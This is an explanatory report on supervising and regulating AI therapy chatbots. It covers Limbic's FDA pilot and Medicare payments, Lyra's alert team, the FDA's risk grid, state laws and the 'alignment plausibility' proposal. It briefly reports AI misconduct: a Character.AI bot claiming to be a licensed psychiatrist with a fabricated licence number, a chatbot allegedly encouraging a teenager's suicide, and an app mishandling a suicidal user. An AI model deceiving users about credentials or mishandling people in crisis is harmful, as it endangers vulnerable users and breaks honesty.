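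Patients have scheduled 20-minute sessions by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* notes that a landline will do, so patients don't need a smartphone or an internet connection. A clinician remains responsible for every patient. According to Limbic, clinicians review each patient's progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can change the treatment or take it over. If a patient seems to be at immediate risk, the clinician follows the usual crisis procedures.

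That clinician works for Limbic, which set up its own medical group to bill Medicare. In *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, a page addressed to groups of Medicare providers, Limbic offers to find suitable patients in their insurance claims, enrol them with a doctor's sign-off and handle both supervision and crises itself. The patient's own doctor receives updates at the start and end of treatment, at milestones and when something goes wrong. This arrangement makes responsibility clearer than in many apps, but it also means the supervisors' jobs depend on the company whose product they supervise.

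Unpacked avoids much of the danger by excluding people at higher risk. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, lists suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia, eating disorders, and frailty in patients over 80 as reasons not to use it. MedTech Dive reports that patients must also speak English. These limits are sensible for a new service, but they exclude many of the people who most need help, since suicidal thoughts are a common symptom of depression. Patients who had no such thoughts at enrolment can also develop them in the sixth week, so the service still needs a working way to alert clinicians.

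#### How Unpacked checks the conversation

Software checks each message for risk before the language model receives it, and routes an at-risk patient to a person. A second set of checks examines the model's draft reply for unsafe content and departures from the treatment before the patient hears it. This second set is an important difference from Grow's live safety check, which concentrates on the client's messages. A check on the draft could in principle have stopped the 10.41 reply to the woman with the tablets.

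It is less clear how well the checks work. Innolitics takes its figures from a *Nature Medicine* study of Limbic's technology, in which the risk detector had an F1 score of 0.69. The dataset held 2,626 messages, but the developers appear to have used some of them to tune the detector rather than test it. F1 combines sensitivity, the share of true cases the detector flags, with positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. A score of 0.69 could describe a detector that catches 95% of risky messages but is right in only 54% of its alerts, or one that catches 54% and is right in 95% of its alerts. Clinicians could tolerate the first, whose errors would mostly waste their time, but the second would miss nearly half of the risky messages. The detector for harmful or non-compliant replies scored 0.73, which is ambiguous in the same way.

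The study's main experiment is more encouraging about the AI itself. In it, 227 volunteers were randomly assigned to one session with a licensed CBT therapist, a standard language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. On a standard scale of therapist competence, Limbic's version averaged 4.5 and the standard models 3.2. Limbic's version also outscored the human therapists, and about three-quarters of its sessions scored as high as the top tenth of human sessions.

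But as Innolitics points out, the raters judged single sessions, and the study did not test whether anyone recovered over a course of treatment. The volunteers had also reported no risk of harming themselves. The experiment did not compare sessions with and without clinician supervision, so it can't show what the supervisors add. Someone who thinks they add little could even cite it as support, since those ratings were for the AI's own conversation.

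State law may limit where Limbic can use this design. Colorado has an exception for products on which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules, but it would not cover Unpacked, because Unpacked treats depression and anxiety. On a plain reading of Colorado's law, a clinician would have to join each call.

### The TEMPO pilot

Unpacked can operate without FDA authorisation because of a pilot programme called TEMPO. A company normally needs the agency's authorisation before it can sell software for treating depression. Under *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the FDA can agree not to enforce that requirement while the company collects data from real patients. It can also waive its rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review. The FDA calls this enforcement discretion.

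The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety. Applicants must submit evidence that their device is adequately safe and a reasonable case that it could help patients. They must also propose performance goals and a plan for reporting adverse events and new risks, for example every six months. The agency expects participants to apply for full authorisation later but does not guarantee it.

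TEMPO accepts only devices for use alongside "clinician-supervised outpatient treatment", so supervision is a condition of entry. But the notice does not define supervision. It sets no caseload limit, no minimum share of sessions to review and no deadline for answering an alert. The FDA may settle these points privately with each company, since it asks for a plan to reduce risks, but outsiders cannot tell from the notice what the agency accepted.

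FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot are effective for their intended uses. Admission to the pilot means that the FDA is willing to find out while patients use them. Innolitics is therefore right only in a limited sense when it writes that, by admitting Unpacked, the FDA has agreed there is enough clinical evidence to put it on the market.

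*4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, lists four participants as of 21 August 2026. Limbic and SonderMind are the only two in mental health. SonderMind's smartphone app supplements therapy or medication for adults with moderate depression or anxiety. According to MedTech Dive, it also excludes people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. The pilot should therefore produce useful evidence about lower-risk patients, but it may include too few crises to show how reliably supervisors catch them.

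### How ACCESS pays for it

The money comes from a separate programme, ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched in July 2026. ACCESS pays an organisation for managing a patient's condition over a year, however many appointments that takes. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the maximum for depression and anxiety at $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in a follow-on year.

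Medicare pays 80% of this and the patient owes the rest, but organisations may waive the patient's share. Limbic waives it, so it receives at most $144 for the first year. CMS pays half of that at $12 a month and withholds the other $72 until the year ends. An organisation receives the full amount only if at least 50% of its patients complete the year and meet their targets. It can also lose money if too many of them start similar treatment elsewhere.

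The targets use two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, and a patient must meet both. A score that starts at 10 or above must fall by at least five points on the PHQ-9 or four on the GAD-7, and a score that starts below 10 must finish below 10. A man who starts with 16 for depression and 12 for anxiety would count as a success if he finished with 11 and 8, although a depression score of 11 is still high enough to qualify for the programme. CMS describes these as minimum improvements, not as the goal of treatment.

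This formula gives Limbic a reason to treat people effectively but little direct reward for catching a dangerous conversation. A patient who deteriorates badly counts the same as one who doesn't change, and up to half of the patients can miss their targets at no cost to Limbic. Safety therefore depends on other parts of the two programmes. CMS can remove organisations that fail its safety standards and plans to publish their results, while the FDA expects companies to report adverse events.

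The rates also limit how much supervision a service can afford. Suppose a clinician costs $72 an hour to employ. Limbic's $144 per patient would then pay for two hours of the clinician's time a year, even if Limbic spent nothing on software, telephones or enrolment. Twelve 20-minute sessions last four hours, so the clinician could not listen to them all. A clinician who worked 1,500 hours a year would need 750 patients to cover their own cost. Investors could subsidise a smaller caseload for a while, and reading a transcript is quicker than listening to a call. But a service that relied on this payment would still have to supervise mostly by exception.

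Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the programme's low rates are almost based on the assumption that participants will use new technology, and that Limbic is "less scale-limited by clinician supply". Others doubt that the rates are workable at all. In *‘The economics just don’t work’*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, one critic says she welcomed the model until she saw what it would pay. Participants also give up ordinary Medicare billing for the patients they enrol, so they can't charge separately for extra sessions with a therapist when a case proves difficult.

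Neither Limbic's announcement nor Harper's interview gives the actual number of patients per clinician. That number would be more informative than any description of the supervision, because a clinician can know each of 60 patients but not each of 750.

Results will take longer. Organisations could report the first final scores in late February 2027, for patients who enrolled on the first day, because they may report them up to 180 days before the end of the year. Limbic must send CMS interim scores about every three months, but CMS uses them only for monitoring and evaluation. People tend to enrol when they feel particularly bad, and some would have improved without treatment, so a good success rate would not by itself show that the AI or its supervisors caused the improvement.

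### Lyra's round-the-clock team

Lyra Health, another US mental health provider, combines human therapy with an AI tool. In *What AI With “Human-in-the-Loop” Means at Lyra* (2026), the company says therapists keep full control of treatment and review their clients' conversations with the AI. Software detects possible risk, stated or implied, and immediately sends those conversations to a 24-hour care team. Despite the title, this is supervision by exception, because nobody approves the AI's replies before clients see them.

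The permanent team addresses the most obvious weakness in Grow's arrangement, which is that an alert goes to a therapist who may be off duty. If Lyra's software had flagged the sleeping tablets at 10.58, someone on duty could have contacted the woman that night, though that person would not have known her as her therapist did.

Lyra's therapists also get AI summaries of the main themes of a client's conversations. These save time, but they can leave out the kind of failure that supervision is meant to find. "Discussed sleep and work stress; practised a breathing exercise" would accurately describe most of the woman's evening, and a therapist who read only that would have no reason to open the transcript. Lyra Health does not say how often therapists read more than the summary, or how long a client in danger waits for the night team to respond.

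## The view that supervision should depend on what the tool does and for whom

Requiring approval and relying on alerts both apply the same arrangement to every user of a tool. A graded approach would vary supervision according to what the tool does and for whom. A mood diary for adults might need only an occasional audit, while a chatbot that diagnoses depression in teenagers might need a clinician to follow each patient. Regulators are familiar with this approach, since medical device law already imposes far lighter requirements on tongue depressors than on pacemakers.

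The FDA has explored this idea in the most detail, first with an expert committee in November 2025 and then in a discussion paper in August 2026.

### The committee's hypothetical patient

On 6 November 2025 the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice is not binding, about generative AI devices for mental health. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The chair, Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion to products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent such conditions, which excluded general-purpose chatbots.

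The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the case the committee considered. An adult with major depressive disorder is sometimes tearful because of growing stress. The patient has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software, so a healthcare provider prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, which the patient uses alone at home. The FDA then changed the case in stages and asked what the committee would want at each one.

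The committee thought the device, used with a prescription, could bring therapy to people sooner, especially in rural areas. It wanted clinicians involved mainly before and after the conversations. The provider should first check for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use or a metabolic condition, and agree with the patient on a plan in case the symptoms get worse. Afterwards, the provider should be able to see how the patient uses the device. Neither FDA summary mentions a demand that clinicians approve each reply.

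Members also wanted better trials than the usual comparison with a waiting list, which can make a treatment look more effective than it is because the people waiting get nothing. They asked for measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms, and for the rate at which the device misses signs of danger. They wanted testing to go in steps, starting with clinician oversight. Under this approach, close supervision could end once there was enough evidence for a product, although the committee did not say how much would be enough.

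The committee would consider **over-the-counter sale to people already diagnosed** only for mild depression. It wanted strong evidence "equivalent to supervised use", a reliable check that the buyer has a diagnosis, and controls to keep other people from using the device. But checking the diagnosis would not establish that the depression is mild, because a two-year-old medical record can't show how bad it is today and there would be no prescriber to find out.

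When **an over-the-counter device makes the diagnosis**, the user may never have seen a clinician about their symptoms. The committee considered the risk substantially greater in this case, because a diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thinking. Members believed AI systems could not yet do these things reliably. They wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials and a way for the device to stop or hand the user over when it is uncertain.

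Members rated a device that diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness as the riskiest. Someone who is persistently sad could have depression, bipolar disorder or an underactive thyroid, which need different treatments. Members also feared that underserved people would get chatbots while others got human care.

Nicholas Jacobson, the Therabot researcher, had warned the committee earlier that day against rules tied to one diagnosis or to prescriptions. He pointed out that mental disorders often occur together and that many people already use unregulated chatbots. He has an interest in the answer because he develops such a tool, but a device authorised only for depression would still have to turn away many depressed people who are also anxious, or treat them for anxiety without having been tested for it.

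The FDA's category for children and adolescents covered everyone aged 21 and younger. For this group, the committee wanted continuous clinician oversight even when a provider prescribes the device, large trials run by specialists, and a design suited to each age group. It had "strong discomfort" with over-the-counter or autonomous use. RAND found that many people of this age already ask chatbots for help, so a strict rule for devices would not cover much of their actual use.

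### Mild symptoms and the trial that would test supervision

The committee was more comfortable with the device treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe ones. The two mental health products in the TEMPO pilot similarly exclude people with suicidal thoughts. Starting with lower-risk patients is sensible because a mistake is less likely to be fatal. But mild depression often improves without treatment, which makes the device's benefit harder to demonstrate. Good results in that group would also be weak evidence that more seriously ill patients could safely use the device without a clinician.

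The committee also suggested that trials might need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. The direct way to do this is a non-inferiority trial in which everyone gets the same chatbot and half, chosen at random, also get a clinician. Before starting, the researchers decide how much worse the autonomous version may perform, for example two points on the 27-point PHQ-9 depression scale. If the results rule out a larger gap, they can conclude that removing the clinician makes patients' symptoms at most slightly worse.

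Such a trial would be much more informative about supervision than another comparison with a waiting list, but it would be weak on rare harms. When nobody in a group of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If none of 300 unsupervised patients attempted suicide, the rate could still be 1 in 100. Researchers would need about 3,000 patients without a single attempt to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. A trial of ordinary size could therefore show that symptoms improve just as much without a clinician but be too small to settle whether unsupervised use is safe.

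The result would also depend on what the clinicians in the comparison group did. An autonomous device could easily match a supervised one if the "human involvement" was an alert inbox that nobody checked at night. The committee did not specify a standard for this involvement, and a company running the trial would have a reason to choose a low one.

### The FDA's two axes

FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers generative AI in all medical devices, not only those for mental health. The paper has no legal force, and FDA states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

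The FDA's proposed grid classifies a software function by how independently it acts and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

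The FDA's examples come from physical medicine. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while software that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk, even though both only provide information. Among tools that act autonomously, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower-risk than one that orders clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke.

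Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a tool's output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Colorado, by contrast, exempts many wellness tools partly because they carry a disclaimer.

The FDA is also considering whether functions used by patients carry more risk than those used by professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Patients with depression seem especially likely to have this difficulty, because depression can make a hopeless reply seem true. The agency counts both missed and unnecessary escalation as possible harms. Grow Therapy's false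 alarms over panic symptoms are an example of unnecessary escalation.

Three mental health functions might fall on the grid as follows.

| Function | How independently it acts | Consequence of a wrong output | Supervision that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts a client's sleep and mood for their therapist | Gives information, and the therapist decides what to do | Usually limited, since the therapist can ask the client | Periodic audit |
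| Suggests coping exercises to a client between appointments | Directs the client towards an action | Limited on most days, severe if it misses a crisis | Alerts to someone on duty, plus sampled review |
| Diagnoses depression and treats it without a clinician | Acts autonomously | Severe, including missed suicidal thinking or treatment for the wrong illness | A clinician assesses and follows each patient, unless trials show that the device does as well alone |

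The FDA has not specified anything like the last column. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency does not say how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to existing device classes. The grid also doesn't settle which functions count as devices. At the committee meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that wellness products such as his company's app, Ash, can stay low-risk under current rules. If the FDA agrees, such an app might never be placed on the grid, however distressed its users are.

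### Where therapy fits the grid badly

The independence axis works well for software that recommends a drug or orders a test, because there is a clear moment when information turns into action. In talking therapy, the conversation is the treatment, so when a chatbot tells a grieving man that his guilt is understandable, the words can help or hurt him without any further action on his part. A company could call this information, and a regulator could just as reasonably call it autonomous treatment. These descriptions lie at opposite ends of the axis, so the FDA would have to choose between them before using the grid for therapy chatbots.

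Supervision is also already part of that axis. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would treat a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from an autonomous one. A company could therefore lower its product's apparent risk by promising supervision, and then argue that a lower-risk product needs less of it. The solution is to place the product on the axis as if it were unsupervised, and then decide how much supervision would make the risk acceptable. The FDA would also need to decide whether an arrangement like Grow Therapy's, in which clinicians see alerts and a sample, counts as supervision for this purpose, since it is not continuous.

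Neither axis measures how likely a wrong output is. The woman who asked a wellness app for help with sleep began near the low-risk end of the grid, alongside poison ivy, and within an hour she was counting tablets. Innolitics reports that the FDA would judge conversations by where they could realistically lead, because they can start by giving information and move into telling the user what to do. But almost any open-ended conversation about feelings can realistically turn to suicide. If that possibility decides the placement, most chatbots that discuss emotions would fall in the severe column, and the grid would no longer separate a sleep coach from a device for major depression.

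Considering the probability of a harm as well as its severity would help in judging risk. At the committee meeting, FDA official Pamela Scott stressed ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the two. On that basis, a sleep coach for the general public could rank below a depression device even though suicidal people might use either. The company would need good data on how often suicidal people use its tool, which published accounts of existing tools rarely include.

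### Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

Nobody can test every conversation a chatbot might have. The FDA is therefore considering an approach modelled on how the medical profession assesses clinicians. The company would first run the finished product through large numbers of simulated tasks, then confirm its performance under realistic conditions. The second stage could range from a review of past patient records to a prospective trial. In one option, shadow deployment, the product receives real inputs but its outputs don't affect anyone's care.

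According to Innolitics, one proposed test measures how long a device takes to escalate as a conversation gradually becomes more dangerous, and whether it reassures people too readily. The wellness app in the earlier example would have failed on both counts, and a developer could have found this in a simulation long before real users relied on the app.

For monitoring after launch, the options include:

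- repeating the original tests at intervals against thresholds set in advance;
- having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs;
- watching for drift, meaning a gradual decline or change in performance;
- using other AI systems as supervisors, which would themselves need evaluation.

Independent sampled review would be stricter than what Grow Therapy or Limbic does now, because their reviewers work for the companies. Independence would not make the review faster, so the FDA's options supplement an alert system rather than replace it. The agency has not said how large the sample should be, and it is still asking how to divide monitoring duties among manufacturers, clinicians and health care institutions.

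More controversially, the FDA asks whether it could accept greater uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports the idea, arguing that a trial tests one version of a product, while monitoring continues as the model changes, and that the cost of early trials can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so its clients would benefit.

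Two speakers at the committee meeting had already objected to relying on monitoring. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He wanted it to examine drift before authorisation. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, doubted that an understaffed agency could keep track of devices that change constantly.

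The trade seems reasonable for the mood chart in the table, where patients lose little while the company learns from its mistakes. It is much harder to defend for the autonomous depression device, because patients would bear the uncertainty and some mistakes could not be undone. A company should at least have to show beforehand that someone will act on the monitoring results, and how quickly.

### After the comment period

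The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's (RAPS's) *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports a framework built on independence and consequence but asks the FDA to refine it. The Chamber also wants the framework to keep excluding tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device, which would exclude most wellness apps.

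None of this requires the FDA to act. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later.

Congress might act separately. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes Senator Bill Cassidy's discussion draft, open for comment until 1 December 2026, which would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. Cassidy's committee says this division would scrutinize higher-risk tools rigorously and widen access to lower-risk ones. The draft would also let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, which matters for chatbots because a new version can behave quite differently from the one the agency reviewed.

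### The UK and the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions does. Systems that triage emergency patients are also classed as high-risk. A wellness app or general-purpose chatbot with no medical purpose usually isn't, even if suicidal people use it.

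Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them as closely as the risk, the system's autonomy and its context require. These overseers must be able to override an output or stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors. The organisation using the system must choose people with suitable competence, training and authority for this role. But the Act does not require a licensed clinician or specify what share of conversations must be reviewed. In December 2026 these duties did not yet apply to medical devices.

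The UK also regulates software as a medical device according to its intended purpose. Software used in the NHS in England has also had to meet two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both groups must keep a hazard log and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. The officer provides professional supervision of the system, similar to the periodic audit described earlier, and need not read any patient's conversations. Someone who downloads an app at home does not get this protection.

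### Products are easier to grade than people

All these schemes mostly grade the product. The FDA committee went furthest in considering the user, by distinguishing mild from severe depression and adults from minors. But its categories describe who may start using a device, and a user's condition can change later. Zuckerman told the committee that the line between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed because vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She also doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a warning label.

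Suppose a man and a woman download the same authorised chatbot for mild depression. He recovers within a month, but in the third week she loses her job and stops sleeping. She now needs someone to check on her and he does not, although the product, its label and its place on the grid are the same for both. A rule based on the grid would therefore give them the same level of supervision, which would either be too light for her or use scarce clinical hours on him unnecessarily.

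A product rule can deal with part of this by requiring the product to detect the change. The committee similarly wanted an autonomous device to stop or escalate once it detects high risk. A regulator could extend that condition to every tool that treats people, and require more supervision for a user whose answers worsen. The rule's effectiveness would still depend on how well software or clinicians can tell which users are becoming less safe.

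## The view that a clinician requirement is the wrong safeguard

Opponents of a clinician requirement mostly agree that chatbots can harm vulnerable people, but they object to the remedy. App makers and trade groups argue that the requirement slows access to care and doesn't cover the chatbots most people use. Some researchers argue that safety has to come from the design of the whole system. These arguments lead to different policies, so a lawmaker could accept one and reject the others.

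### Access to care

TechNet objects that California's SB 903 would put a clinician bottleneck in front of screening tools. Suppose a county clinic receives 60 screening questionnaires a day and a psychologist needs ten minutes to review each one, which adds up to ten hours of work. A psychologist who can spare five hours a day will review 30, so after one working week 150 people will be waiting. If the law required review only when the software turned someone away, and that happened to 12 of the 60, the psychologist would finish in two hours. A broad rule would therefore create a bottleneck, but a narrower rule could avoid most of it.

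In The Independent's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*, Therabot researcher Nicholas Jacobson argues that protecting the status quo makes little sense because the traditional system "is really failing folks". He also points out that Illinois gave developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. This second point is hard to rebut, because a ban that no evidence can lift treats careful developers like careless ones and gives both less reason to run trials.

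Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through his affiliation with the National Association of Social Workers, replies that today's chatbots do not solve the shortage of therapists. He calls it "such a privileged position" to offer a bot to people with suicidal thoughts because there are too few professionals. The FDA's advisers similarly feared that underserved people would get chatbots while others got human care. But Hillman also says that not everybody who feels sad needs a therapist. Someone who doesn't need a therapist presumably doesn't need one to supervise their chatbot either, so his reply is much stronger for serious illness than for ordinary unhappiness.

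Jacobson's own results give some support to the case for supervision. In the Therabot trial, users had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use the chatbot, but a person monitored every interaction and intervened if a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. The trial is therefore good evidence for widening access to closely monitored chatbots, but much weaker evidence for removing the monitoring.

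Utah is trying a compromise with AI tools that prescribe medicine. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the state's agreement with Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne treatments. Physicians must at first review every prescription, but by the final phase they may review as few as 10%. To move to the next phase, the software must agree with physicians 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", presumably cases in which it must not prescribe. This deals with Jacobson's complaint because the developer knows what evidence would lead to lighter supervision.

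The same test would be hard to use for therapy. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies about mental health agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A chatbot can hardly agree with clinicians 95% of the time if they agree with each other much less often. A therapy version would need a narrower measure, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicide when it should have.

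### The chatbots most people use

General-purpose chatbots appeal to people because they are largely free, work at any hour and involve no insurer, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bans like Illinois's do not cover these chatbots because their makers do not claim to treat mental health.

Two specialised apps responded to the Illinois law in different ways, but neither response gave users in the state a clinician. Ash blocked those users and showed them a message urging them to email their legislators because the law left general chatbots "free to cause harm". Earkick stayed available. In September 2025 its makers changed its description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", according to The Independent.

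Supporters of the laws can reply that the gap justifies extending them rather than repealing them. Pennsylvania is trying to close the gap with its existing licensing rules. On 1 May 2026 its State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over a chatbot called Emilie. According to Holland & Knight, the board alleges that Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a fabricated licence number and offered psychiatric assessments. The company says its characters are fictional and points to its disclaimers.

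If the board wins, what a chatbot tells its users could matter more than how its maker advertises it. But the case would do little about a chatbot that comforts a suicidal person badly without claiming any qualifications.

### Whether bans push people towards ChatGPT

Ash's message suggests that people who lose a specialised tool turn to a general-purpose one. This is plausible, but the company's objection to the law is not evidence of where its former Illinois customers went. Some may have opened ChatGPT, while others may have found a therapist or stopped looking for help.

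RAND's national figures are also poor evidence that the bans pushed people toward general-purpose chatbots. The share of young Americans who ask chatbots for help rose by about six percentage points in a year, around the time the Illinois and Nevada bans began. But only about 5% of Americans live in those two states, so even if the bans had doubled chatbot use there, the national share would have risen by less than one percentage point. Most of the increase must have other causes. The figures do support the argument about reach, because people are turning to general-purpose chatbots in states that never banned the alternatives.

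A better test would be to survey people in Illinois and a neighbouring state before and after the ban about which tools they used and how they fared. Moving from an untested wellness app to ChatGPT might do no harm, but losing an AI coach that alerts your therapist could be serious. Displacement is therefore most worrying when a rule restricts tools that clinics already supervise, as Colorado's does.

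### Laws that put duties on the chatbot

Requiring a professional is only one of several approaches states have taken. Chatlani's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* describes a review of state bills from January 2022 to May 2025 by the psychiatrist John Shumate and colleagues. They found 143 bills related to AI and mental health, and 20 laws in 11 states that dealt with the subject explicitly. The bills fell into four groups, covering professional oversight, harm prevention, patient autonomy and control of data.

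Utah's law relies mainly on disclosure. A therapy chatbot must clearly disclose that it is not human, and its maker must protect users' health information. This prevents one kind of deception and lets companies keep operating, but knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not make its advice safe. The woman with the sleeping tablets, for example, presumably knew she was typing to an app. The Los Angeles Times describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that reassures anxious users, while small print below warns them to treat everything it says as fiction.

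New York's law also requires chatbots to detect possible self-harm and refer the user to a crisis hotline or other help, and to repeat every three hours that they are not human. The reminder will probably appear rarely, since OpenAI reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, The Indian Express). The referral duty matters more, but it sets a low standard. The wellness app might well have met it by displaying a crisis line at 10.58, even though it had mishandled the remark about her sister at 10.41.

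California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, it covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions for customer service and some video games. The law could arguably cover ChatGPT. Earkick avoided the Illinois law by changing how it described its product, but a company cannot avoid SB 243 that way because the California definition depends on what a chatbot can do.

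Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reports that operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content. From July 2027, they must also report the number of crisis referrals they issued to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. The law firm O'Melveny notes that injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

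The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company that reports 50,000 referrals may have identified most of the people in danger, or it may have shown the crisis line to everyone who mentioned a bad day. A low number could mean that few users were in crisis or that the software missed them. The office would learn much more if companies also had clinicians read a random sample of conversations and report how many should have led to a referral.

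A newer California statute, Adam's Law, comes closer to this. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Newsom signed it in September 2026, the same month he vetoed SB 903, and it takes effect in July 2027.

The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) lists crisis referrals, alerts to parents and checks on users' ages among the requirements of Adam's Law, which OpenAI endorsed. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, independent auditors must also check operators' compliance and send their findings to the state's Attorney General, who will oversee incident reports as well. The audits matter because under the other laws outsiders would mostly have to rely on a company's own claim that its protocol works. But Adam's Law protects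 children, so it would not cover the woman in the example, who is 26.

Australia's regulator goes further in one respect, because its position can cover a general-purpose model whatever purpose its maker states. According to Williams and colleagues, a developer whose system people use for medical purposes must either prevent that use or show that it is safe. This requirement does not depend on a clinician being present.

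Preventing health use and showing that the system is safe both have problems. Preventing health use would require recognising it, which is hard because a conversation about missed shifts can turn to suicide within half an hour. A chatbot that then refused to continue would leave the person alone in a crisis. Showing that the system is safe is the better option, but the developer needs to know what evidence would count.

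### Alignment plausibility

Williams and colleagues try to answer that question with a standard they call alignment plausibility. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. They borrow "plausibility" from medicine, where a company that wants to sell a new product explains why it should work. The maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for example, can show how its light signal tracks blood flow. The maker of a therapy chatbot would similarly have to explain why its methods should produce safe behaviour, and support each step of the explanation with evidence.

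Some developers already train models on a written list of principles, known as a constitution, but Williams and colleagues find these lists too general for clinical use. A principle such as "be helpful" does not specify that a chatbot should withhold reassurance that would help someone avoid their fears, or gently question a distorted belief instead of agreeing with it. They want mental health professions and people with experience of mental illness to help write a clinical constitution. Putting the values in writing would also let clinicians and regulators dispute them.

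The developer must then show that training instils those values. This is hard because developers often use one model to judge another's replies and then train a third to imitate the judgements. If the judging model favours replies that keep people talking, it can pass on that bias however good the constitution is. Williams and colleagues therefore want clinicians to help label the training examples, and developers to measure the model against its stated values at each stage.

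Finally, the developer must oversee the system in use. Williams and colleagues criticise current monitoring for concentrating on suicide and self-harm while missing harms that build up over months. For example, a man might ask a chatbot every night whether his racing heart means a heart attack. Each answer is accurate and kind, but each makes him more likely to need another the next night. A filter that checks single messages would miss this pattern, but someone who read a month of his conversations would see it quickly.

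Williams and colleagues want oversight to resemble clinical supervision more than content moderation, with attention to growing dependence and distorted beliefs. This makes their proposal a weaker argument against human supervision. They do not say that a licensed professional must do the work, but someone has to decide whether a user's nightly questions have become a problem, and clinicians are trained to make that kind of judgement.

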